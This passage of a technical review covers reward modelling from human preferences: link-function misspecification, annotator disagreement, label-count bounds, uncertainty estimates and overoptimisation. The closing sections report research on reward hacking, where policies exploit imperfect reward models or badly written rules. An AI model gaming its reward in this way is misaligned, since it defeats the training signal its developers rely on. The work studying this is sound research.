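If the model is correct, G and H agree in large samples, and the sandwich formula reduces to the H⁻¹/n of the Wald interval. If the model is wrong, the formula still gives a valid standard error for θ̂ as an estimate of θ°, but it does not move the centre of the interval towards θ*. In the single-pair example it also leaves the width unchanged, because the fitted probability matches the observed frequency and a binary label's variance depends only on its probability. A version that sums each annotator's gradients before squaring also allows for dependence among that annotator's labels, which matters when annotators disagree.

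### When annotators disagree

Suppose that 70% of people have a reward difference of +1 between two responses, and the other 30% have a difference of −4. Each person follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly. If every label comes from a randomly chosen person, the first response wins with probability

0.7 · σ(1) + 0.3 · σ(−4) = 0.512 + 0.005 = 0.517.

The fitted difference is log(0.517/0.483), or 0.069, whereas the mean difference is 0.7 − 1.2 = −0.5. The signs differ because the logistic function flattens out. Someone with a difference of −4 already picks the second response 98% of the time, so a stronger preference would barely change that person's labels.

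| Quantity | Value | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people who favour the first response | 70% | A vote in which each person counts once and makes no mistakes |
| Pooled preference probability | 0.517 | The chance that a random person picks the first response on one occasion |
| Fitted reward difference | 0.069 | The difference that would produce this probability if everyone had the same reward |
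| Mean reward difference | −0.5 | The average benefit, if one unit of reward means the same for everyone |

The choice of target affects the policy. If τ = 0.5 and the reference policy picks each response half the time, using the fitted difference produces a policy that picks the first response 53% of the time, compared with 27% using the mean difference.

Estimating the mean difference requires an assumption that we cannot test with labels because, as the first section explained, labels determine a reward difference only relative to the annotator's noise. If the minority's true difference were −1 and its members were four times as consistent as the other annotators, all label probabilities would stay the same, but the mean would be +0.4.

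One label per person cannot show whether people disagree, because a population in which everyone has a difference of 0.069 gives the same frequency. Repeated labels can show this, since if each person labels the pair twice, the two labels agree 71% of the time in the divided population and 50% of the time in the uniform one. The clustered sandwich variance also helps when labels are repeated. If 100 people label the pair ten times each, the ordinary standard error of the fitted difference is 0.063 and the correct one is 0.139. This correction widens the confidence interval, but the fitted difference still estimates 0.069 rather than −0.5.

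With many responses, maximum likelihood amounts to a voting rule. Suppose that both responses in a pair come independently from the same distribution D, and that the reward model can give every response its own score. Setting the derivative with respect to r(y) to zero gives

E[P(y preferred to y')] = E[σ(r(y) − r(y'))], with y' drawn from D.

The left side is the average share of comparisons that y wins, known as its Borda score. The right side increases with r(y), so the fitted rewards rank responses by Borda score. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves this for any "hidden context", meaning information that affects labels but is not given to the reward model, such as who the annotator is. It also uses voting theory to show that annotators may gain by misreporting their preferences. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) defines the Borda score relative to the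 distribution of the comparison responses, so changing that distribution can change the ranking.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that a Borda winner can lose to an option that beats every other option head-to-head. For example, let A beat both B and C 51% of the time, and let B beat C 95% of the time. B wins 72% of its comparisons on average and A wins 51%, so B is the Borda winner and the fitted reward ranks it first. Whether this is a defect depends on the purpose. B nearly ties with A and beats C by a wide margin.

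A Bradley-Terry model fit to individual labels should assign a small reward difference to pairs that divide annotators. But *Diverging Preferences* (2024) concluded that reward models trained on all annotations or on aggregated ones give similar reward differences whether annotators are divided or largely agree. Aggregation is one explanation, because a majority vote gives a 70–30 split the same label as a unanimous choice. Developers can also fit personalised reward models, which Liu and colleagues discuss. These avoid pooling people's preferences during estimation, but a single policy for everyone still requires a rule for combining their rewards.

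### What an unknown increasing link leaves identified

Suppose instead that everyone has the same reward, and that the analyst knows only that the link is increasing. Replacing each reward difference z with an increasing function m(z), and adjusting the link to compensate, leaves every label probability unchanged. But most choices of m do not produce valid reward differences. The difference between a and c must equal the difference between a and b plus the difference between b and c, so m has to satisfy

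m(u + v) = m(u) + m(v).

If u and v range over intervals, the only increasing solutions are m(z) = kz with k > 0. The labels then determine the reward up to a positive scale and a separate constant for each prompt. Kallus (2025) proves this in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* for prompts with at least three responses, if the labelled pairs contain enough combinations of differences.

With only three responses and an unknown link, rewards of 0, 1 and 3 are indistinguishable from rewards of 0, 1 and 10. The three differences have the same order in both sets, so some increasing link can produce the same preference probabilities from either. Ruling out one set requires many prompts with different reward gaps, and the same link must apply to all of them.

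Some kinds of annotator disagreement satisfy this condition. If people share a reward but differ in how careful they are, the pooled link is an average of increasing functions, so it is also increasing. The logistic form is then wrong, but an unknown-link method still applies if the mix of annotators does not depend on the pair. The 70–30 population does not satisfy the condition because its members have different rewards.

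Noise can also vary between responses, for example if some are harder to judge. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) gives each response a Gaussian reward with its own mean and standard deviation. Pairwise labels don't determine the scale of these rewards or a constant shift in them, so the paper fixes both with two anchors, which are thresholds that annotators judge each response against. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1, and a response passes the first 84% of the time and the second 50% of the time. A Gaussian is above its mean 50% of the time and above the point one standard deviation below its mean about 84% of the time, so this response's mean and standard deviation are both 1.

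A still weaker assumption is that the better response wins more than half the time, while the link function can otherwise vary arbitrarily from pair to pair. The labels then determine only the sign of each reward difference. Kallus explains that these signs can identify a linear reward up to scale, but generally not a flexible one.

### Learning a policy without choosing a link

Since the scale of the reward remains unknown, a fixed penalty τ has no definite meaning. Kallus therefore caps the policy's average divergence from the reference policy at κ and maximises the reward within that limit. Doubling every reward does not change the resulting policy. The method covers a family of divergences, including Kullback-Leibler.

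As in direct preference optimisation, each candidate policy implies a reward difference for each labelled pair, namely the difference between the two responses' log-ratios log(π/π_ref). Call it the policy's index. If the policy class contains the best policy, the label probability is some increasing function of that policy's index. Kallus proposes three ways to find it:

- PSPO fits the best increasing curve to the labels for each candidate policy, and picks the policy with the highest resulting likelihood. For a given policy this is easy, because sorting the pairs by index reduces it to a standard one-dimensional problem.
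- OSPO estimates the share of wins at each value of the index by smooth regression, and then maximises the likelihood with that curve plugged in. Errors in the curve affect the policy only through second-order terms. Because the curve need not increase, the method cannot tell an index from its negative, so it settles the sign afterwards by checking which version correlates with the labels.
- RSPO ranks pairs against other pairs. It looks for a policy whose index is usually higher on pairs where the first response won than on pairs where it lost, which requires no estimate of the link.

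Error in these theorems is the root-mean-square distance between the learned and ideal log-ratios, after the rescaling and shift that bring them closest. The theorem for PSPO guarantees convergence but gives no rate. For simple classes of policies, OSPO and RSPO both have an error of order √(log n/n), about the rate that a known link would give. For richer classes, their errors can differ greatly. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the error in one case that Kallus works out falls like n^(−1/4) for OSPO and n^(−1/12) for RSPO, so halving it takes 16 times as many labels with OSPO and 4,096 times as many with RSPO.

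Besides a common link, these results assume that the class contains the best policy, that the labelled pairs cover what the reference policy produces, and that no other index in the class matches the right one too closely through a nonlinear curve. Bounding policy error by index error also requires a fixed minimum probability for every response the reference policy can produce. A language model spreads its probability over an enormous number of long responses, so that minimum would be tiny, and Kallus does not say how the constant in the bound depends on it. If the class does not contain the best policy, each method approaches its own best fit, and no theorem limits how far that is from the best policy.

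Kallus tested the methods on simulated labels from an average of two shifted logistic curves. In the synthetic experiment, at the largest shift, a response better by 0.5 wins only 51% of the time, compared with 88% under the unshifted curve. This departs much further from the logistic form than an occasional misclick would. With 1,000 labelled pairs and ten possible responses, all methods did well when the link was logistic. As the shift grew, direct preference optimisation deteriorated and OSPO remained the best. PSPO was stable but less accurate. RSPO also deteriorated, because the version Kallus ran replaces the ranking objective with a logistic loss, which the theorem does not cover.

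A second experiment trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, on 5,000 prompts with labels simulated from another model's scores. Direct preference optimisation again performed worse as the link became less logistic, and this time RSPO was the most stable alternative. Kallus ran only four replications and advises reading the results qualitatively. Neither experiment shows how far human annotators depart from the logistic link.

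### Following a majority vote

Zhang and Ying (2025), in *Sign-SZPO*, give up on estimating reward differences and use only their signs. Their algorithm trains a policy with d parameters θ. Each iteration works as follows:

1. Draw a random vector v from a standard normal distribution, and form a second policy with parameters θ + μv, where μ is a small step.
2. Run both policies, collecting N pairs of batches with D trajectories in each batch.
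3. Ask which batch in each pair is better, and take a majority vote.
4. Move θ a short distance along v if the second policy won the vote, and along −v if it lost.

The direction v is random, and the vote only determines whether to move forward or backward along it. For a small step, the second policy is better when v has a positive inner product with g, the gradient of the policy's value. If the vote is always right, the average move is proportional to √(2/π) · g/‖g‖, which points along the gradient. Most of each move is noise, however. With 10,000 parameters, v has a length of about 100, and its component along g averages about 0.8 after the vote sets its sign.

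Zhang and Ying assume that the link is smooth and increasing, that it is symmetric, and that it has a positive slope at zero. They also assume that the policy's value is a smooth function of θ. For trajectories of H steps and T iterations, the expected length of the gradient at the policy they return is at most of order

√d · ( √(H/T) + 1/(√F'(0) · N^(1/4)) + √ε_D ),

up to logarithms, where F'(0) is the slope of the link at zero. The number ε_D is the smallest gap in value that comparisons of batches of size D can reliably detect, and it is at most of order H/√D. Halving all three terms takes 64 times as many labels and, because the batches must also grow, about 1,000 times as many trajectories. A small gradient means that small changes to the policy no longer help much, but a much better policy may exist elsewhere.

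Batches are necessary because chance can make the worse policy win more often. In the earlier example, the risky policy had a higher average reward than the safe one but won only 49% of single comparisons. When annotators compared the average rewards of batches of ten trajectories, it won 81% of comparisons. More votes do not remove this problem when D is small. Zhang and Ying acknowledge that people may not be able to judge large batches accurately. Choosing the best μ also requires some knowledge of the link near zero.

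They tested the algorithm on two simulated robots, with labels generated by either a logistic or a linear link. Their earlier algorithm, ZPG, uses the same random perturbations but assumes a logistic link to convert the labels to reward differences. The table gives the average returns of the final policies.

| Method | HalfCheetah, logistic | HalfCheetah, linear | Hopper, logistic | Hopper, linear |
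|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model with policy optimisation | 9 | −37 | 195 | 195 |
| Online DPO | 537 | 305 | 1,250 | 1,213 |
| ZPG | 1,734 | 1,346 | 3,079 | 2,831 |
| Sign-SZPO | 1,589 | 1,542 | 3,055 | 3,006 |

When the link changed, Sign-SZPO lost about 50 points on each robot, while ZPG lost 388 on one and 248 on the other. These runs all used N = 1 and D = 1, so there was no majority vote. Converting a single label through any symmetric link presumably gives one of two opposite values, so ZPG would differ from Sign-SZPO mainly in step length. The reward-model method did badly even when the assumed link was correct, so the link also explains little of the difference between the other methods.

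### Several imperfect sources

Labels often come from several sources, such as different annotators, experts and automated judges. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, keep a known link and allow each source to be wrong. In each of K rounds, M sources compare a trajectory from the current policy with one from a fixed reference policy. An ideal annotator would prefer the first with probability p_k, and source m prefers it with probability p_k^m. The assumption is that, for every source,

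Σ_k |p_k^m − p_k| ≤ ω.

Regret here is the shortfall in the ideal probability of beating the reference policy, added up over the rounds. With a linear reward in d features and known transitions, the regret of their algorithm is at most of order

d√(K/M) + dω,

up to logarithms. No algorithm can guarantee less than the order of the larger of √(K/M) and ω. The part with ω has a short proof. Let one of two actions be better by ω/K in preference probability, and let every source report 50–50 in all cases. The sources stay within their budget and reveal nothing, so for at least one choice of the better action, any algorithm picks the worse one in at least half the rounds on average and loses ω/2.

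Pooling the labels and ignoring their errors can lead to much higher regret. Shi and colleagues construct a problem in which an optimistic algorithm that does this has regret of order ω√K. Its confidence set allows for random noise but not for bias, so the set may exclude the true preference function, and the algorithm then keeps exploiting the biased estimate. With 10,000 rounds, four sources and ω = 10, ω√K is 1,000, while the two terms of the better bound are 50 and 10, ignoring constants and d. Shi and colleagues' own algorithm avoids this problem by giving less weight to comparisons on which the plausible reward functions disagree strongly, since a biased label there can distort the estimate most.

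More sources reduce the random part of the error but not the bias. In the same example, the two terms are equal at 100 sources, and adding more helps little. If the transitions are unknown, a further term of order √K does not fall with M, because every source labels the same trajectories. The algorithm also needs an upper limit on ω. If the true value exceeds that limit, the only guarantee is the trivial one that regret is at most K.

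The budget suits rare or temporary errors better than lasting disagreement. The annotator who misclicks 5% of the time prefers a response that is better by 4 with probability 0.934 instead of 0.982. If every round had such a pair, the deviations would total about 480 over 10,000 rounds and keep growing in proportion to K. Sources that always differ about tone or length would have the same effect. The bound then no longer implies that the average regret per round approaches zero, and the lower bound shows that no algorithm can guarantee that it does.

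### Cyclic preferences

The 70–30 population can produce a cycle when we add a third response whose reward is halfway between those of the other two. A and C are the two responses from before, and B is the new one. The majority gives A, B and C rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the minority gives them −4, −2 and 0. Each person's ranking is consistent, but in the pooled labels B beats A 52.9% of the time, C beats B 52.9%, and A beats C 51.7%.

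No reward function reproduces these majorities with any increasing symmetric link, because a reward that puts B above A and C above B must also put C above A. Maximum likelihood returns a ranking anyway, and the pairs decide which one:

- With equal numbers of labels on all three pairs, C is ahead of A by 0.03.
- With labels only on A–B and B–C, C is ahead of A by 0.23.
- With labels only on A–C, A is ahead by 0.07.

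The misfit is hard to detect. After training on all three pairs, the model predicts that A beats C 49.2% of the time. The true rate is 51.7%, and it takes about 1,600 labels on that pair for the difference to reach two standard errors.

One alternative is to drop the scalar reward and look for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Such a policy always exists for a finite set of responses if it can choose at random. Kallus cites work by Munos and colleagues (2024) that optimises an equilibrium of this kind. In this example, the policy chooses A and C 38% of the time each and B 23% of the time. This resolves the cycle, but the policy depends only on how often each response wins, not on how much people care, so it treats A and C alike although their mean rewards are −0.5 and 0.

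### The case for and against the logistic link

A Bradley-Terry model can rank responses correctly even if its logistic link is wrong. Suppose that all annotators share one reward and an increasing link, and that both responses in each pair are drawn independently from the same distribution. A response with a higher reward then has a higher Borda score so, by the earlier argument, a sufficiently flexible Bradley-Terry model ranks all responses correctly given unlimited labels. Developers roughly meet the sampling condition when they draw both responses from one policy. The common links are also nearly the same for moderate reward differences, so a logistic fit often approximates the size of these differences as well as the order of the responses.

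There are also practical reasons to keep the logistic link. With a linear reward, the logistic likelihood is concave and supports confidence sets that hold at finite sample sizes. The unknown-link methods above bound a policy's error only up to unspecified constants and give no comparable intervals for reward differences. Replacing the link also doesn't address disagreement over the reward itself, which may well be the more serious problem when annotators come from different groups.

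The case against relying on an assumed link function is strongest when the sizes of large reward differences matter. With a 5% rate of misclicks, a true difference of 5 has a fitted value of 2.82. At τ = 1, the penalised objective would then multiply the odds of the better response by 17 instead of 148. More labels only narrow the confidence set around the wrong value. The ranking guarantee also fails when the pairs form chains, as in algorithms that replace a weak comparison policy with stronger ones in stages.

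Developers can check for this by labelling pairs that connect distant parts of the data. In the first example of this section, the fitted model predicts that B beats A 33% of the time, when the true figure is 71%. About thirty direct comparisons of A and B would expose the error, but more labels on the original pairs never would. If held-out labels follow a single increasing curve other than σ, Kallus suggests estimating that curve from a first fit and then refitting the policy with it. Training stays almost as simple as with the logistic link, but Kallus leaves the method's guarantees to future work.

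## What do the bounds say about reward models in actual use?

Most of the worked examples so far had ten or fewer unknown weights. A reward model for language has thousands, even if developers train only its last layer. Liu and colleagues list 4,096 features for LLaMA 7B, 8,192 for LLaMA 70B and 12,288 for GPT-3.

### Labels for 4,096 features

Suppose that the reward is linear in 4,096 fixed features, that reward differences are at most 2, and that the target is a root-mean-square error of 0.1 over the labelled pairs. With the unknown constants set to 1 and the δ term dropped, the basic bound asks for

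d/(γ²ε²) = 4,096/(0.105² × 0.1²) ≈ 37 million labels.

A bound that uses each pair's own slope avoids one factor of 1/γ and requires d/(γε²) comparisons, or about 3.9 million. The table varies one input at a time.

| Change | Basic bound | Local-slope bound |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37 million | 3.9 million |
| Error of 0.4 instead of 0.1 | 2.3 million | 240,000 |
| Reward range of 4 instead of 2 | 1.3 billion | 23 million |
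| Effective dimension of 200 instead of 4,096 | 1.8 million | 190,000 |

An error of 0.1 is a strict target because it limits the root-mean-square error in preference probabilities to 2.5 percentage points, compared with 10 points for an error of 0.4.

These numbers show how the requirement scales with its inputs, but they are poor predictions of how many labels a real project would need. The constants alone change the estimate a great deal. With its constants worked out and δ = 0.05, the earlier formula for an exact minimiser gives 9.8 million labels instead of 37 million. Large-sample theory gives 1.6 million if the labelled responses are nearly equal in reward. The assumptions also fit language models only loosely, because the features usually change during training and nobody knows the true range of the rewards.

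The last row of the table applies only if the labelled pairs differ mainly along 200 directions and the true reward depends little on the others. An analyst who has chosen λ can compute the effective dimension from the features before collecting any labels, but this calculation doesn't show whether the other directions matter to people.

### How large are the datasets?

The first four rows below use preference dataset sizes from *RewardUQ*. The fifth row is PRISM, in the form used in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*. The values in the last two columns come from the local-slope formula with a reward range of 2.

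| Dataset | Pairs | Source of the labels | Error with 4,096 features | Largest dimension for an error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 26 million | People and AI | 0.04 | All 4,096 |
| Tulu 3 (8B mixture) | 273,000 | Split not given | 0.38 | 287 |
| Skywork preferences | 77,000 | Split not given | 0.71 | 81 |
| UltraFeedback | 62,000 | AI | 0.79 | 65 |
| PRISM | 42,306 | People | 0.96 | 44 |

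The basic bound allows errors above 2 for the three smallest datasets, which are no better than the errors from giving every response the same reward. Reward models trained on such datasets do learn something, so either their effective dimension is much smaller than 4,096 or the bound is far from tight, and probably both are true.

AI labels are cheap enough to collect by the million, but they reflect the reward implicit in the labelling model's choices. If this reward differs from people's by 0.3 (root mean square over the labelled pairs), even unlimited AI labels would leave an error of 0.3. With an effective dimension of 200, the local-slope formula gives the same error for about 21,000 human labels. Adding AI labels therefore helps only until their bias dominates the error, and measuring that bias requires human labels.

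The PRISM count also overstates how much information people provided. About 1,500 people scored responses from several language models, and the analysts turned those scores into pairs by marking the higher-scored response as preferred. Pairs that share a response share its score, so they are dependent, much like pairs split from a ranking.

### What agreement between annotators implies

Agreement rates between annotators provide a rough check on the assumed reward range. If each annotator prefers the first response with probability p, two independent annotators agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Under the Bradley-Terry model, the agreement rate is 50% when the rewards are equal, 61% when they differ by 1 and 79% when they differ by 2. Agreement above 79% on a pair would mean that its rewards differ by more than 2.

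*A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) uses 50 tasks from RewardBench, a public test set for reward models, drawn from those that its ten best models most often got wrong. Three doctoral students in computer science labelled each task, and their majority vote matched the benchmark's answer 98% of the time.

A majority vote hides some individual disagreement. If each student independently matched the benchmark 92% of the time, the majority would match it 98% of the time, but two students would agree only 85% of the time. The 92% rate corresponds to a reward difference of about 2.4 on a typical pair. Increasing the range from 2 to 2.4 raises the local-slope requirement from 3.9 million to 5.4 million labels.

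Ordinary comparisons probably produce less agreement, because RewardBench pairs have a designated right answer and these annotators were specialists. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, the disagreement rates were 31% for search relevance and 44% for product taglines. If we read these as the chance that two workers disagree, they imply typical reward differences of about 1.4 and 0.7. A range of 2 is then plausible for many pairs, but the slope floor depends on the most unequal pair in the dataset.

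Agreement rates can't separate weak preferences from differences between people. The analysis of PRISM allowed for one kind of difference by letting an annotator's reliability depend on personal characteristics. Estimated reliability was higher for people aged 55 to 64 than for the baseline age group, and lower for people unsure whether they had used a language model directly. The reported 95% intervals for these effects exclude zero, with half-widths of only 0.006 and about 0.009. But the interval formula treats every pair as independent, although each annotator contributed about 28 pairs on average. Intervals that grouped the pairs by annotator would probably be much wider, so the evidence for these differences is weaker than it looks.

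### Calibration and accuracy on new pairs

A reward model is calibrated if responses that it predicts will win 70% of the time do win about 70% of the time. *RewardUQ* measures miscalibration by grouping predictions into bins and averaging the gap between the predicted and observed frequencies. The average gap was below 0.1 for every method on two sizes of Qwen3 model trained on UltraFeedback and tested on RewardBench. The smaller model's predictions clustered around 50%, and its firm predictions were slightly overconfident.

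A gap of 0.1 between the predicted and true probabilities causes a larger error in the reward difference when people strongly prefer one response. If the model predicts 90% and the true probability is 80%, its reward difference is 2.2 instead of 1.4. Calibration on RewardBench is also weak evidence about individual preference probabilities, because each pair has one fixed answer instead of repeated votes. Suppose people would choose the right answer 95% of the time on every pair in a group. A model that predicts 70% for each pair and ranks 70% of them correctly counts as calibrated, but its reward difference is 0.8 instead of 2.9.

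RewardBench is at least a test on pairs from outside the training set. In *RewardUQ*, methods that froze the language model's features did much better with features from a reward model already trained on Skywork's 26 million pairs than with features from the general-purpose Qwen3. Methods that also trained the features depended less on the starting point. This supports the earlier suspicion that a linear analysis is only as good as its feature map. The students' check on RewardBench labels suggests that reward models' failures on the hardest items are mostly the models' mistakes rather than errors in the benchmark.

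A reward model that scores well on new pairs from a fixed test set can still be inaccurate on the responses chosen by a policy that searches for high rewards. Tang and colleagues' coverage coefficient can quantify this for best-of-N sampling, which generates N responses and keeps the one with the highest fitted reward. This selection makes a response at quantile u of the fitted reward N·u^(N−1) times as likely. The root mean square of this ratio is N/√(2N − 1), which is 8 for N = 128. A reward model with a root-mean-square error of 0.1 on ordinary responses could therefore have an average error of up to 0.8 on selected responses.

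### Ensembles and last-layer intervals

The most common practical measure of uncertainty is the disagreement within an ensemble. Developers train several reward models, or several small output heads on one language model, and take the standard deviation of their scores. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change which response is preferred, so the scores may disagree only by such a constant, which has no meaning. *RewardUQ* adds a penalty that keeps the rewards centred near zero to prevent this.

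A last-layer method instead freezes the features and computes a standard error √(φᵀH⁻¹φ) for each response, as in the Wald interval. *RewardUQ* leaves the slope weights σ', which are never above 1/4, out of the matrix H so that updating it takes less computation. If the prior contributes little to H, this makes the standard errors at most half their proper size. Multiplying them all by a common factor can correct their average size, but H still gives pairs with nearly certain labels the same weight as informative pairs.

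*RewardUQ* compares both approaches with two others, one that trains several low-rank adapters and one that trains a single DPO model with random dropout. It counts a prediction as confident if the intervals for the two responses do not overlap. Its main score rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident errors. The last-layer method did best in most settings, but an ensemble of output heads did better on UltraFeedback.

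The bounds on preference probabilities were violated by less than 0.01 on average. This measure compares averages within bins, so it is not a coverage rate. It also does not penalise width, so bounds of 0 and 1 for every pair would score perfectly.

Researchers can count how often intervals contain the truth only if they know the true reward, which in practice means simulating it. The heterogeneous-feedback paper did this with three reward weights, two reliability weights and between 200 and 600 labels, averaging over 2,000 trials. Nominal 95% intervals contained the true weights 95 to 96% of the time. For individual rewards, coverage was 92 to 95%, and close to 95% with 600 labels. The simulation generated labels from the same model that the analysis assumed, so it supports the large-sample formula but does not test the assumptions.

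The paper then applied the formula to a reward model with 2,048 features, trained on PRISM. For two film reviews with estimated rewards of 0.494 and 0.472, the interval for the difference ran from −1.14 to 1.18. For an annotator with a reliability of 1, this means the preference probability could be anywhere from 24% to 77%. In the scaling exercise, large-sample theory predicts a similarly wide interval, with a typical half-width of 0.96, when 80% of the PRISM pairs are used for training and the responses have nearly equal reward.

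The interval is probably wider than it needs to be. Its formula adds the variances of the two rewards, on the grounds that the responses come from different language models. But the same estimated weights score both responses, so the variance should be calculated from the difference between their features, as in the earlier Wald interval. A second example in the paper, on a different prompt, has nearly the same interval width. This suggests that much of the uncertainty is common to all responses and would cancel when one reward is subtracted from another.

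*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses conformal prediction, which adjusts intervals using a held-out set. Each held-out example gets a score measuring how far its interval must expand to include the observed rating. With 999 held-out examples, the 900th smallest score determines how far to expand a 90% interval for a new example. If new examples come from the same distribution as the held-out set, the interval contains the new rating at least 90% of the time on average, even if the reward model is wrong.

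This guarantee concerns numerical ratings, not a reward inferred from comparisons. A response that people rate inconsistently will have a wide interval no matter how much data the developers collect. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee also no longer applies once training moves the policy away from the distribution of the held-out examples.

Pan and colleagues tested the method on three datasets by measuring each model's squared error on the half of the test examples it was most confident about. On HelpSteer, a dataset of helpfulness ratings, the error was 0.387 for their method, 0.433 for an ensemble and 0.437 for dropout. On UltraFeedback, the figures were 0.383, 0.473 and 0.949. Each method produced its own predictions and uncertainty estimates, so the gains may come from either. The results table has no coverage rates. Pan and colleagues claim less reward hacking and better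 alignment in the abstract, but they tested only the reward model and leave broader tests of policy training to future work.

### Did uncertainty improve the policy?

The heterogeneous-feedback paper tested policies using best-of-N sampling with the PRISM reward model. For each of 805 prompts, a 7-billion-parameter model generated 128 responses. The plain method picked the response with the highest fitted reward, and the pessimistic method picked the one with the highest lower confidence bound. A separate reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, scored the selected responses.

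| Candidates per prompt | Plain | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 253.0 | 254.7 |
| 40 | 294.7 | 299.8 |
| 60 | 276.2 | 281.9 |
| 80 | 258.9 | 261.6 |
| 128 | 244.3 | 249.7 |

Pessimism improved the score in every row, by 0.7 to 2.2%. The paper also tested pessimistic versions of three other selection rules. In total, the pessimistic version did better in 17 of 20 comparisons. These comparisons reuse the same prompts and have no error bars, so they are weaker evidence than independent experiments would be.

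The gains may be small partly because of the choice of baseline. The penalty applies to each response's own reward, which amounts to setting the reference vector v to zero in Zhu and colleagues' method. If most of the uncertainty is common to all responses, the penalty is nearly constant and rarely changes which response scores highest. Penalising uncertainty about the difference from a typical response to the same prompt would avoid this problem, but the paper does not test it.

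Ensemble members trained on the same labels can make the same mistakes, and their agreement can then make a wrong prediction look certain. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it.

### Overoptimisation

Both columns of the table peak at 40 candidates and then fall. The responses selected from 128 candidates scored lower than those selected from 20, although their fitted rewards must have been at least as high if the smaller sets were subsets of the larger ones. This is overoptimisation, in which optimising the fitted reward more strongly lowers the true reward. The pessimistic method made the drop slightly smaller, but its scores still peaked at 40 candidates.

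Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton made the best-known early measurement in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human annotators, trained smaller proxy models on its labels, and then optimised policies against the proxies. For best-of-N sampling, they described the gain in gold reward as

D(α − βD), with D = √K,

where K is the policy's Kullback-Leibler divergence from its starting point and α and β are fitted constants. The gain is largest at D = α/(2β). At twice that value of D, which means four times the divergence, the formula gives no gain at all. Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data too, but found no simple law for how it changes α and β.

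Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose such a law. They find that the achievable gain grows roughly like √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons. In their theoretical model, every response has an independent Gaussian reward with mean μ and standard deviation s, and a fraction p of all responses are suitable for a given prompt. Two limits then apply to any policy:

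- A policy with divergence K can gain at most s√(2K). For any t > 0, a standard entropy inequality bounds t times the gain by K + t²s²/2, and the best choice of t gives this limit.
- M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. A response that nobody compared has expected reward μ, so the policy can gain no more than the expected maximum of the compared ones, which is at most s√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

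Both limits hold for noisy Bradley-Terry labels as well as noiseless ones. With 300,000 comparisons across 1,000 prompts and p = 0.001, the data limit is about 3.6s. Ten times as many comparisons raise it to 4.2s. The divergence limit reaches 3.6s at K = 6.4, so allowing a larger divergence has no further benefit in this model and risks overoptimisation.

The slow growth comes from the assumption that rewards are independent, which means that labels on some responses give no information about others. A linear reward model, by contrast, transfers information between responses with similar features. If labels determined a linear reward almost exactly, the policy could keep improving on new responses and the limit based on M would not apply. The result therefore doesn't contradict the earlier 1/√n rates, which describe the shortfall from the best policy under a model that generalises.

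The experiments suggest that the independent-reward model is at least partly accurate. Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and formed up to 300,000 pairs. The square-root-logarithmic law explained 97 to 99% of the variation in performance and fitted better than linear or square-root growth in every setting. But √log M rises by only 35% between 1,000 and 300,000 comparisons, so the law is hard to distinguish from other slow-growing curves. The gold model also supplied all the labels, so the experiments do not show how real annotators' disagreements or errors would change the law.

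Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same problem, although it uses no separate reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that DPO and related methods show similar declines at higher divergences. This fits the earlier observation that the DPO likelihood can leave the probability of uncompared responses undetermined.

### How developers use reward models now

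Reward models trained on preferences still score responses during policy training, but the 2026 papers also use them to build new reward models. Aouad and colleagues took all their labels from Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward instead of annotators, and *RewardUQ* started its new models from Skywork's reward models. In both cases, errors in the old model can pass into the new one, and collecting more labels from the same source does not remove them.

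Liu and colleagues' 2026 survey describes another alternative, reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, which relies on tasks whose answers a program can check. Pan and colleagues list DeepSeek-R1 among the systems that depend heavily on preference-based training, but according to DeepSeek's own 2025 paper on the model, the developers used rules to reward correct answers in mathematics and code, and reward models to capture human preferences on general prompts. They avoided neural reward models in the reasoning-only version, R1-Zero, because of reward hacking. When a rule supplies the whole reward, the link function and the label counts above do not apply, although a policy can still exploit a badly written rule.
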